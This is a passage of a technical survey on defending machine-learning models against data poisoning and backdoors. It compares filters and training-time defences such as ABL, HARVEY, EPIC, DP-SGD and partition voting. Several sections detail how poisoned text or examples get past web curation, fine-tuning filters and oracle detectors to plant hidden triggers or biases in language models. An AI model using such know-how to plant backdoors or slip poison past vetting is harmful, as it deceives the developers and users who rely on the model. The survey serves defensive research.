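A filter that catches 60% of the poison would be good enough against an attacker who plants 250 documents. If the attacker plants 10,000, a filter with TraceGuard's average detection rate of 98.4% would leave 160, which may or may not be enough for the attack to succeed. The size of the dataset doesn't affect this calculation. A developer therefore can't judge whether a detection rate is high enough without some idea of how many documents an attacker could plant.

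A filter's average detection rate can also be misleading. One attacker's documents are likely to have a lot in common, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average of 90% could mean that it catches every document in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth.

False positives are a bigger problem at this scale. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag around 1.5 million clean documents alongside at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer could discard them all and lose only about 1% of the data, but nobody could check them by hand to find out whether an attack had occurred.

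Some filters also have weaker theoretical guarantees when poison is sparse. When 0.00016% of the data is poisoned, the spectral signatures proof applies only if the averages of the poisoned and clean groups are more than 1,900 standard deviations apart.

The figures of 100 and 250 documents come from one kind of attack, and more complex behaviour might take more. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. These experiments also don't show that 250 documents would get past a filter, since the poison went straight into the training data. Documents that turn into gibberish may be fairly easy to filter out.

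### What ordinary web curation removes

Developers already filter web text for quality before they train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of web pages. They simulated the attack by replacing existing comments with poisoned text in pages that a web crawler had already collected. They then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models.

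They broke the journey into three stages and multiplied the probabilities:

- **Access.** Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section that they could detect. This probably overstates an attacker's access, because some sites require an account or moderate their comments.
- **Extraction.** The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.
- **Filtering.** Of the pages that still contained poison, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules about such things as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Together that is 5.5%.

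The overall probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. This is a small share of the web, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, and they consider this feasible with automated posting.

The filtering stage removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but it also removed 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. The filters were discarding pages with comments in general and could barely tell poisoned ones from the rest. A developer who relaxed them to keep more good text would let in more poison at nearly the same rate.

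Whether poison survives depends on its type. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from text that repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the poison that made plausible false claims kept its meaning, because a faithful rewrite preserves the claim. Text placed in online adverts never reached the training data, because the extracted text doesn't include the adverts' main content.

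Poisoned text that reaches the training data may not have a lasting effect either. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models became more likely to favour that company. Later instruction tuning on clean data weakened the bias. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

### Fine-tuning data from users

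Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so developers can spend more time filtering each example. Some developers collect this data from users' conversations, which lets any user contribute poison. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack whose unusual goal is to make the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions that other users contributed.

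The default dataset had 5,040 ordinary examples and 100 poisoned ones. Several existing filters performed poorly, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and a perfect filter scores 1.

The filter's F1 score of 0.378 means that it detected at least 23% of the poisoned examples. The rate would be about 23% if everything it flagged was poisoned, and higher if some of it was clean. Furukawa and Oprea say that the filter missed most of the poisoned examples, so the rate must have been below 50%.

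With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. As with the gibberish backdoor, a filter can remove much of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to succeed.

### Filters that know how the attack works

All of these filters had to work without knowing the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences that know exactly what the attacker has done. Their poison consists of ordinary questions with short, harmless-looking answers. The answers came from a language model that had been made to favour a chosen subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), and the researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to that subject. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it.

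Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The two main filters each had a basic version, for a defender who suspects poisoning but knows no details, and an "oracle" version, for a defender with inside knowledge. The first filter looked for unusually common words, and its oracle version had a clean copy of the dataset for comparison. The second used a language model as a judge, and its oracle version received a full description of the attack and its subject.

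| Filter | Phantom Transfer examples flagged | Performance on other poisoned datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | Flagged 100% of a conventional backdoor |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | Flagged 100% of one covert dataset and 0% of another |
| Language-model judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | Flagged 100% of a conventional backdoor |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | Flagged 100% of both covert datasets |

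The researchers tested only the basic filters on the conventional backdoor, and both easily found its odd trigger word. They tested the oracle versions on the covert datasets, which come from earlier work where training on narrow, innocuous-looking material changed a model's behaviour more broadly.

No filter flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples. On a clean dataset, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so the judge flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones.

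The attack also survived filtering and retraining. Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, religion or other category, and counted how often it named the attacker's subject. After retraining on data with a random 10% removed, GPT-4.1 named the subject in 33% to 80% of its answers, depending on the subject. After retraining on data filtered by the oracle judge, it did so in 22% to 66%.

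Another defence had a language model paraphrase every answer. The paper calls the reductions marginal, which seems to understate them. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and for Stalin from 59% to 22%. But it didn't stop the attack, and the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two of the remaining defences, did not prevent the attack on any of the four subjects. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three. It identified which of five datasets an example came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

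These results are weaker evidence against filtering than they first appear, because the datasets were entirely poisoned by default. Suppose a share p of the data is poisoned, and a filter has detection rate r and false-positive rate f. The poisoned share after filtering is

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If half the data is poisoned, a filter with r = 90% and f = 5% brings the share down to 9.5%. If all of it is poisoned, filtering only makes the dataset smaller, and p′ stays at 100%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also rely on a contrast between poisoned and clean examples, which a fully poisoned dataset doesn't have.

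The poisoned share of the data determined how well Phantom Transfer worked. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors, where the number of poisoned examples mattered and the share did not. An attacker who controls only a small share of the data would probably achieve little with Phantom Transfer.

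The objection doesn't explain all the results. Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean, and the backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. The low detection rates are also a problem at any poisoning rate, because a filter that flags poisoned and clean examples equally often leaves p unchanged.

Draganov and colleagues show that knowing how an attack works may not be enough to filter it out. They didn't try a built-in defence, so their results are no evidence that changing the training procedure would do better. They also didn't test whether people could spot the poison.

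### Why checking each source separately can mislead

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data makes the poison stronger, whereas an attack that depends on the poisoned share should get weaker. The title refers to homeopathy's claim that dilution strengthens a remedy.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request included the name Michael as the trigger, and none of the lists contained a German word. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written without the German instruction and for requests that didn't mention Michael. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none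 of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data provides a contrast with the poisoned examples, in which the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger always appear together. Nothing in the poisoned examples shows which of the two goes with German, and regularisation tends to make the model link German to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or any link to German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

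A small regression with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model recognises the task by nine features and the trigger by one, and on poisoned examples, where all ten are present, their weights must add up to 1. Regularisation penalises one large weight more than many small ones, so each feature gets 0.1. On an unrelated prompt that mentions Michael, only the trigger feature is present, so the output is only 0.1. Adding clean examples requires the nine task weights to add up to 0. The best solution now sets all nine to 0 and the trigger's weight to 1, so the same prompt produces an output of 1.

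Adding clean data also strengthened poisons other than hidden signals in numbers. In a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The resulting model labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In another experiment, the poison was a set of answers that cheated on simple tasks, paired with a prompt that openly asked for cheating. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

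This is a problem for a developer who vets each data source before combining them. One way to vet a source is to fine-tune a small model on it and look for odd behaviour. In the German experiment, the poisoned and clean sources would both pass this test, because the backdoor appears only when the developer trains on the two together.

Partial filtering could even help the attacker. If a developer replaced some of the poison in a heavily poisoned source with clean data of the same kind, the poisoned share might move closer to the level at which the backdoor is strongest. Nobody has tested this with a real filter. The effect needs a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples, so removing enough of the poison would still work as a defence. The effect is strongest when the clean data closely matches the poison in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened it.

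Testing a model trained on the combined data would avoid the blind spot only if the test prompts happened to include the trigger. The developer would also have to repeat the test after adding any new source, even a clean one.

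## Training that finds and discards poisoned examples

Backdoor examples are often among the first that a model learns. Several built-in defences use this to find poisoned examples during training, so the developer doesn't have to run a separate filter first. However, some of these methods take as long to find the poison as a filter would.

### Why models learn backdoors quickly

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine backdoor attacks, one at a time, and tracked the average loss on the poisoned and clean images. With every attack, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images in the first few epochs, and with six of the nine, the poisoned-image loss was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and at higher poisoning rates.

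The likely reason is that a backdoor is easy to learn. To recognise birds, a network has to learn many features that vary from picture to picture, but to respond to a trigger it only has to link one pattern to one label. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned examples.

Two of the nine attacks, which work on the network's internal representations, were exceptions to this rule because they slowed the learning of the poisoned images. The rule also describes an average, so some poisoned images still have a high loss early in training. Clean images catch up later. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on data poisoned with BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on each poisoned image, Li and colleagues found that only 26% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

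A targeted attack without a trigger gives the model no such shortcut. The most harmful examples in these attacks don't stand out by their loss, so EPIC, described below, uses a different criterion to find them.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning: isolate, then unlearn

Li and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), starts by widening the gap between poisoned and clean images. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the usual loss ℓ with

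sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5.

While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, its sign flips and training pushes it back up. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label, so a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near a loss of 0.5, but poisoned images are so easy to learn that their loss falls below it anyway.

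After these 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the BadNets test, all of the isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% without the sign flip.

The model then trains normally for 60 epochs on the whole dataset, including the isolated images, to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, ABL minimises

(average loss on the other 99%) − (average loss on the isolated 1%).

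The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the attacker's label for the isolated images. Because these images all share the trigger, this breaks the link between the trigger and the label.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, ABL isolates 500 images and leaves at least 4,500 poisoned ones in the training set, so its success depends on unlearning the images it isolates. When Li and colleagues instead deleted those images and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. Unlearning them cut the attack's success rate to 3%.

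Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It did worst against an attack that combines features of ordinary images (29.8%), one that varies the trigger from image to image (18.5%) and Blend (16.2%). Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is difficult because its faint overlay resembles patterns found in clean images.

ABL adds little to the training time. Isolation took about 230 seconds, just under 10% of a roughly 40-minute run. When the training data was clean, ABL still unlearned 500 clean images, but accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%.

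ABL also remained effective against more poison than most attackers could plant. With half of the dataset poisoned, it kept the success rates of four attacks between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, two of the four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, though Li and colleagues point out that a dataset with that much poison should not be used for training.

### Splitting and reweighting: DBD, D-ST and CBD

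Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, instead treat images with a high loss as suspect. This works because their defence, DBD, first trains most of the network without labels, teaching it to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. A network trained this way places a picture of a dog near pictures of other dogs, even if the attacker has added a trigger and labelled it "bird".

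DBD then freezes that part of the network and trains only the final layers, using the labels. The poisoned dog now looks like a labelling mistake and gets a high loss. DBD keeps the labels on the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, removes them from the other half, and fine-tunes the whole network on both. The network can still learn from the unlabelled pictures, but they no longer carry the attacker's label.

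Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with 5% of the data poisoned in most attacks and 2.5% in a clean-label attack. The attack success rate was below 2% in every case. They also simulated an attacker who knew the network's design and tuned the trigger to make the poisoned images cluster together during the label-free stage. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on an undefended model and 1% on a model trained with DBD.

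D-ST, which appeared beside HARVEY in the first comparison, instead relies on poisoned images being more sensitive to transformations than clean ones, according to Zhao and Wressnegger. It sorts the dataset into clean, suspicious and poisoned groups, trains a feature extractor on all three for 200 epochs, and then trains a classifier for another ten.

CBD trains two models instead of splitting the dataset. According to *Mendata* (2023), which tests CBD as a rival method, CBD trains the first model on the poisoned data for only five epochs, long enough to learn the backdoor but not much else. It then trains the second for 100 epochs, adjusting the weight of each example so that the second model's internal representations are statistically independent of the first model's. The second model should therefore learn what the first one missed. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*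 explains CBD in causal terms, treating the trigger as a confounder that creates a misleading link between the picture and its label.

The first phase needs to be long enough for the first model to learn the backdoor, but short enough that it doesn't also learn much of the ordinary task. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best number of epochs varied with the attack.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a decoy branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. During training on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 100% in the decoy branch and fell to zero in the main one. The method needs extra loss terms to keep the two branches apart in both their internal representations and their predictions, and it usually failed when the researchers removed either kind of term.

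### HARVEY: learn the backdoor in order to find it

DBD and D-ST try to recognise clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this is the harder task, because clean images vary so much, and that it is easier to train a model to recognise the poison. HARVEY does this in four stages:

1. It trains a model on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and treats the half with the lowest loss as probably poisoned. On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, if all 5,000 poisoned images fall in that half, they make up 20% of it.
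2. It trains a new model from scratch over 20 rounds. In each round, the model spends ten epochs learning the most suspicious images and one epoch unlearning the images that currently look clean. HARVEY then uses the model to split the whole dataset again, and passes the more suspicious half of the suspect images to the next round.
3. It rescues clean images that it has wrongly grouped with the poison. By the last round, the model is so biased towards the attacker's label that most clean images with that label look poisoned too. The model from the first round still knows something about ordinary images, so HARVEY uses it to separate the two.
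4. It discards the remaining suspects and trains an ordinary model for 100 epochs on everything else.

HARVEY scores images with a loss called reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and reverse cross-entropy swaps their roles. It is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k, and qₖ is 1 for the image's label and 0 for every other class. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Zhao and Wressnegger replace the zeros with a tiny number ε and write C for −log ε. The term for the label disappears because log 1 is 0. Every other class contributes C·pₖ, and the probabilities of those classes add up to 1 − p, so the loss is

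C(1 − p).

The loss ranges from 0, when the model is certain of the label, to C, when it gives the label zero probability. HARVEY sets its threshold at C/2, so an image is suspect if the backdoored model gives its label a probability p above 50%. If C is 9.21, the threshold is about 4.61. An image with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.92 and is suspect, while one with p = 0.2 has a loss of 7.37 and counts as clean.

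(Zhao and Wressnegger give ε as 10⁻⁵ and C/2 as 4.6052. That figure corresponds to ε = 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻⁵ would give 5.76. The slip makes no difference to the method as long as the threshold really is half of C.)

They credit much of HARVEY's precision to this choice of loss, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. For a given model, cross-entropy, −log p, and the reverse loss, C(1 − p), rank the images in the same order, so only the threshold can change the split. When they tried cross-entropy, they set the threshold at 5, which counts an image as clean only if the model gives its label a probability below 0.7%. HARVEY then discarded too many clean images, and clean accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%, depending on the attack. A threshold of log 2, about 0.69, would have split the images just as C/2 does for the reverse loss. The practical advantage of the reverse loss is that its midpoint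 is an obvious threshold.

Unlearning the clean images matters more. Without that step, clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 88%, and the attack success rate rose to as much as 8%.

HARVEY also discarded about 1,000 to 5,000 of the 45,000 clean images (2% to 11%) in the five attacks that poison 10% of CIFAR-10, judging by its precision and detection rates. On clean datasets, the final models were at most 1.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, but Zhao and Wressnegger don't report how many images HARVEY removed from these datasets.

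### How the defences compare

Zhao and Wressnegger tested all five defences against the same six attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Trojan (which uses an optimised patch), IAB (which generates a different trigger for each image) and CLB (a clean-label attack). Their main tests used a small network (WRN16-1) and a larger one (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10, and ResNet34 on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images in 200 classes). The poisoning rate was 10% for every attack except CLB, which poisoned half of the attacker's target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet.

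These are the attack success rates for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the average clean accuracy in the last row:

| Attack | No defence | ABL | CBD | HARVEY | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Trojan | 100% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Blend | 100% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 55.5% | 99.9% |
| CLB | 100% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
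| IAB | 100% | 6.3% | 69.1% | 0.8% | 22.0% | 83.2% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 55.8% | 32.7% | 1.2% | 99.7% | 15.3% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.8% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 91.8% |

The averages in the last row are calculated here from the individual results because Zhao and Wressnegger's printed averages for ResNet18 don't match their rows. For instance, they give D-ST's lowest accuracy as 86.51%, but the lowest figure listed is 89.93%. The printed averages for D-ST's accuracy and HARVEY's attack success rate are correct if each includes a seventh attack with the printed worst-case value, so the table may be missing a row. For the other two networks, the averages for all five defences match their rows, and only the average accuracy of the undefended models is slightly off.

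HARVEY was the only defence that stopped every attack. Its worst result in the main tests was an attack success rate of 1.8%, on the small network. On that network, five of the six attacks succeeded against D-ST more than 98% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger say this is because a small network can't learn the ordinary task well enough to recognise clean images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, ABL cut the average clean accuracy from 57% to 47% and did not stop the Blend attack, which had a success rate of 99.99%. DBD failed against all six attacks. In five of them, it put at least 95% of the poisoned images in the half of the data it treated as clean, so the poisoning rate there was almost 20%, about double the rate in the original dataset.

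HARVEY's advantage comes with a longer training time. The table gives the hours that Zhao and Wressnegger report for each defence on one graphics card. GTSRB is a set of about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | CBD | HARVEY | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 19.25 |
| GTSRB | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.43 | 16.21 |
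| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.19 | 3.48 | 3.60 | 5.68 | 10.59 | 114.13 |

On CIFAR-10, ABL took 8% longer than ordinary training, CBD 15% and HARVEY 83%. D-ST took more than three times as long and DBD 37 times as long, largely because DBD's label-free stage lasts 1,000 epochs. ABL and CBD, the two fastest, lost the most accuracy on both ResNet18 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Zhao and Wressnegger describe HARVEY as slower than ABL and CBD in the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, which agrees with these figures. They mistakenly describe it as slightly faster in the version posted online in July 2026.

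The hours probably understate the compute a developer would need for ABL and CBD, because they appear to be for single runs. Zhao and Wressnegger tried ABL with six values of γ and reported the best defensive result, and they chose among several lengths for CBD's first phase. Six runs of ABL would take about 3.4 hours on CIFAR-10, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure which run gave the best defence.

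Zhao and Wressnegger, who ran these tests, also built HARVEY, a rival to the other methods they tested. Their results for ABL on the small network are reassuringly close to those that Li and colleagues reported, but their results for DBD are far from those of Huang and colleagues. Both teams tested DBD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and a faint Hello Kitty picture as the Blend trigger. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 1.7%, and Zhao and Wressnegger reported 99.9%.

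The poisoning rate was 5% in the first case and 10% in the second, but that difference doesn't seem enough to explain the gap, because Huang and colleagues report that DBD still worked at 20%. Either DBD is very sensitive to details of the set-up or one team's implementation had a problem. A developer considering DBD would need to test it on their own data, which is slow even for small images, at 19 hours a run.

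### EPIC: finding poison that has no trigger

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC mainly for targeted attacks, and none of the six attacks in that comparison was targeted. To make a model mislabel one chosen image, the poisoned examples need gradients that resemble the gradient for that image with the wrong label, so that training on them changes the model's weights in much the same way.

The attacker can make only small changes to each poisoned image, and for many images those changes are too small to help the attack. Yang and colleagues took 500 poisoned images and looked for the smallest group that could make the attack succeed on its own. That group was about 8% of the images when the model was trained from scratch, and about 90% when only the last layer of an existing network was trained.

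These effective poisons can be identified because their gradients become isolated early in training. Each one starts as a different picture and moves towards the target in its own way, so it resembles neither its own class nor the other poisons. Effective poisons aren't the examples with the highest loss or the ones the model is least sure about. Yang and colleagues tried dropping both kinds, and lost more clean images without removing the effective poisons.

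EPIC trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs, then searches at regular intervals for isolated examples. For each class, it chooses a set of central examples ("medoids") so that every image has a gradient close to that of at least one of them. It assigns each image to the nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other images assigned to it.

Suppose a class has ten images, and each gradient is a single number. Six are at 0, three are at 5 and one is at 20. If EPIC picks three medoids, it chooses one image at each value, giving groups of six, three and one. It drops the image at 20 and continues training on the other nine. Real gradients have far too many numbers for this to be practical, so EPIC uses an approximation that needs less computation, based on the input to the network's last layer.

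Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 versions of CIFAR-10, each with 1% of its images poisoned by an attack called Gradient Matching. They also tested two of the standard filters, allowing a direct comparison between a built-in defence and sanitisation. Attack success here is the share of the 100 datasets on which the model mislabelled the chosen image. The percentage after EPIC's name is the share of images it picks as medoids.

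| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2:33 |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1:50 |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1:35 |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1:28 |

All three EPIC settings were faster than either filter and stopped more attacks. Yang and colleagues' claim that EPIC needs almost no extra time is true only if the developer accepts a large loss of accuracy. The fastest setting added 13% to the training time and reduced accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points. It was fast partly because it discarded more data. The most accurate setting lost about 2.5 points but took 41% longer than ordinary training.

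The trade-off was much better for developers who adapted an existing network. EPIC cut the success rate of an attack called Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% when only the last layer was trained, and from 80% to 0% when the whole network was fine-tuned. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger. It reduced the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, but clean accuracy fell by 6 points. Yang and colleagues didn't include simpler backdoors such as BadNets because those attacks had low success rates in their setting.

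EPIC's central assumption is also the opposite of that behind spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for poisoned examples that resemble one another. Koh and colleagues beat several filters by giving each poisoned example close neighbours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could do the same with gradients might get past EPIC. They expect this to be computationally difficult but didn't test it.

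### How much of this is still sanitisation?

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) argues that training on suspect data simplifies data preparation and reduces the cost of cleaning. Its method trains a backdoored model to tell poisoned samples from clean ones, much as HARVEY does. The developer no longer has to prepare the data before training, but the training procedure has to detect the poisoned samples instead.

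HARVEY's first three stages took more than half of its running time on CIFAR-10. They took 0.53 of the 0.95 hours, slightly more than an ordinary training run. The final training took the other 0.42 hours, less than usual because the dataset was smaller. HARVEY follows the same basic procedure as spectral signatures. It also returns the cleaned dataset along with the finished model, which changes how overhead should be calculated if the developer trains other models on that dataset.

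DBD and D-ST also sort the data, but they keep using the suspect images during training. A developer could save the images that DBD rates as trustworthy as a cleaned dataset, but this would discard half the data. EPIC discards examples as a filter does, though which ones it discards depends on how one particular model trained.

ABL and CBD fit the description of built-in defences better. CBD only changes how much each example counts. ABL produces a short list of suspect examples but leaves most of the poison in the dataset, so a developer would have to run it again to train a second model. The list could still help someone investigating an attack. The filter in *SAGE* needs two confirmed poisons, which would be easier to find among ABL's 500 suspects than among random images.

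Detection during training is still vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works. Li and colleagues recognise that poison with a high loss could get past ABL, but they knew of no way to create it without controlling the training, and left the question open. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an attacker who adds many copies of one clean image, hoping that the method will mistake them for the poison. The backdoor succeeded at most 2.6% of the time, although clean accuracy fell as low as 88%. They didn't test a backdoor designed to be learnt slowly, and their six attacks included neither of the two that had slowed learning in Li and colleagues' experiments.

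## Training that limits the influence of every example

A defence that limits the influence of every training example doesn't need to detect poison, so an attacker can't evade it by making poison look clean. But it also reduces the influence of clean examples. Some of these defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction can't change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples.

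### Differentially private training

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop the results of an analysis from revealing any one person's data. It can also help defend against poisoning, because it limits how much any single example, including a poisoned one, can change a model.

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD, the usual procedure for limiting each example's influence, first clips every example's gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If C is 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. DP-SGD then adds random noise, which helps to hide any one example's remaining influence.

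Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ.

Suppose training on clean data has probability p of producing a model that does what the attacker wants. If δ is 0, replacing one example can raise this probability to at most e^ε·p. Each further replacement multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the limit after k replacements is e^(kε)·p.

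With ε = 0.5, one poisoned example can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most 1.65, but ten can multiply it by up to 148. If p is 0.1%, the limits are about 0.16% and 15%. With 14 poisoned examples, the limit passes 100%, so the guarantee is worthless. If δ isn't 0, the δ terms also add up, to about 227δ for ten examples. An attacker who alters 1% of CIFAR-10 controls 500 images, and keeping the factor at 148 for that many requires an ε of 0.01 and far more noise.

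In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues tested DP-SGD against Bullseye Polytope, one of the attacks used against EPIC. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The attack succeeded every time against both an undefended model and DP-SGD at the two lower noise levels. The highest noise level reduced the success rate to 85%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 70%. Retraining took eight minutes with or without the defence.

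They also trained whole networks on data in which 5% of the images carried a small patch as a backdoor trigger. DP-SGD added 6% to the training time and again reduced clean accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The attack success rate fell from 70% to 50% when the patch was a noisy checkerboard, but rose from 80% to 94% when it was a Firefox logo. This may be because a small, unchanging pattern is among the few things a model can still learn despite the noise DP-SGD adds.

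Geiping and colleagues list these results by noise level rather than ε, so we can't tell from them how tight the group bound is. The results do show that DP-SGD can add almost no training time and still be a poor trade-off between protection and accuracy.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each example's influence by using it to train only one of many models. The method, DPA, gives each example a hash, a number calculated from the example alone. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values. The remainder after dividing the hash by k determines which of k parts the example joins. The developer trains one model on each part, and all k models vote on every new input. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the class with the lower index number.

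The hash matters because it fixes which part each example goes into. If the developer assigned examples to parts in the order they arrived, an attacker who inserted one image could move all the later ones to different parts. The developer also has to sort each part and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces an identical model.

Adding or removing one training example therefore changes one part and at most one vote. The most damaging change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction can't change after

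ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

additions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. The developer calculates ρ against every other class and takes the lowest value.

Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 12, with the other six votes scattered. If the winner also wins ties, ρ is 10, because ten switched votes would tie the vote at 22 and the winner would still win. If the runner-up wins ties, ρ is 19/2 rounded down, or 9. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may have a different hash and be assigned to another part. A certificate of 10 therefore covers ten added images but only five altered ones.

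The proof holds whatever the poison looks like. Calculating the certificate doesn't require clean data, whereas calculating the guarantee that Steinhardt and colleagues derived for filters does. The formula applies whether the developer starts from the clean dataset or the suspect one, so if the two are within ρ changes of each other, they would lead to the same prediction.

### What the vote costs

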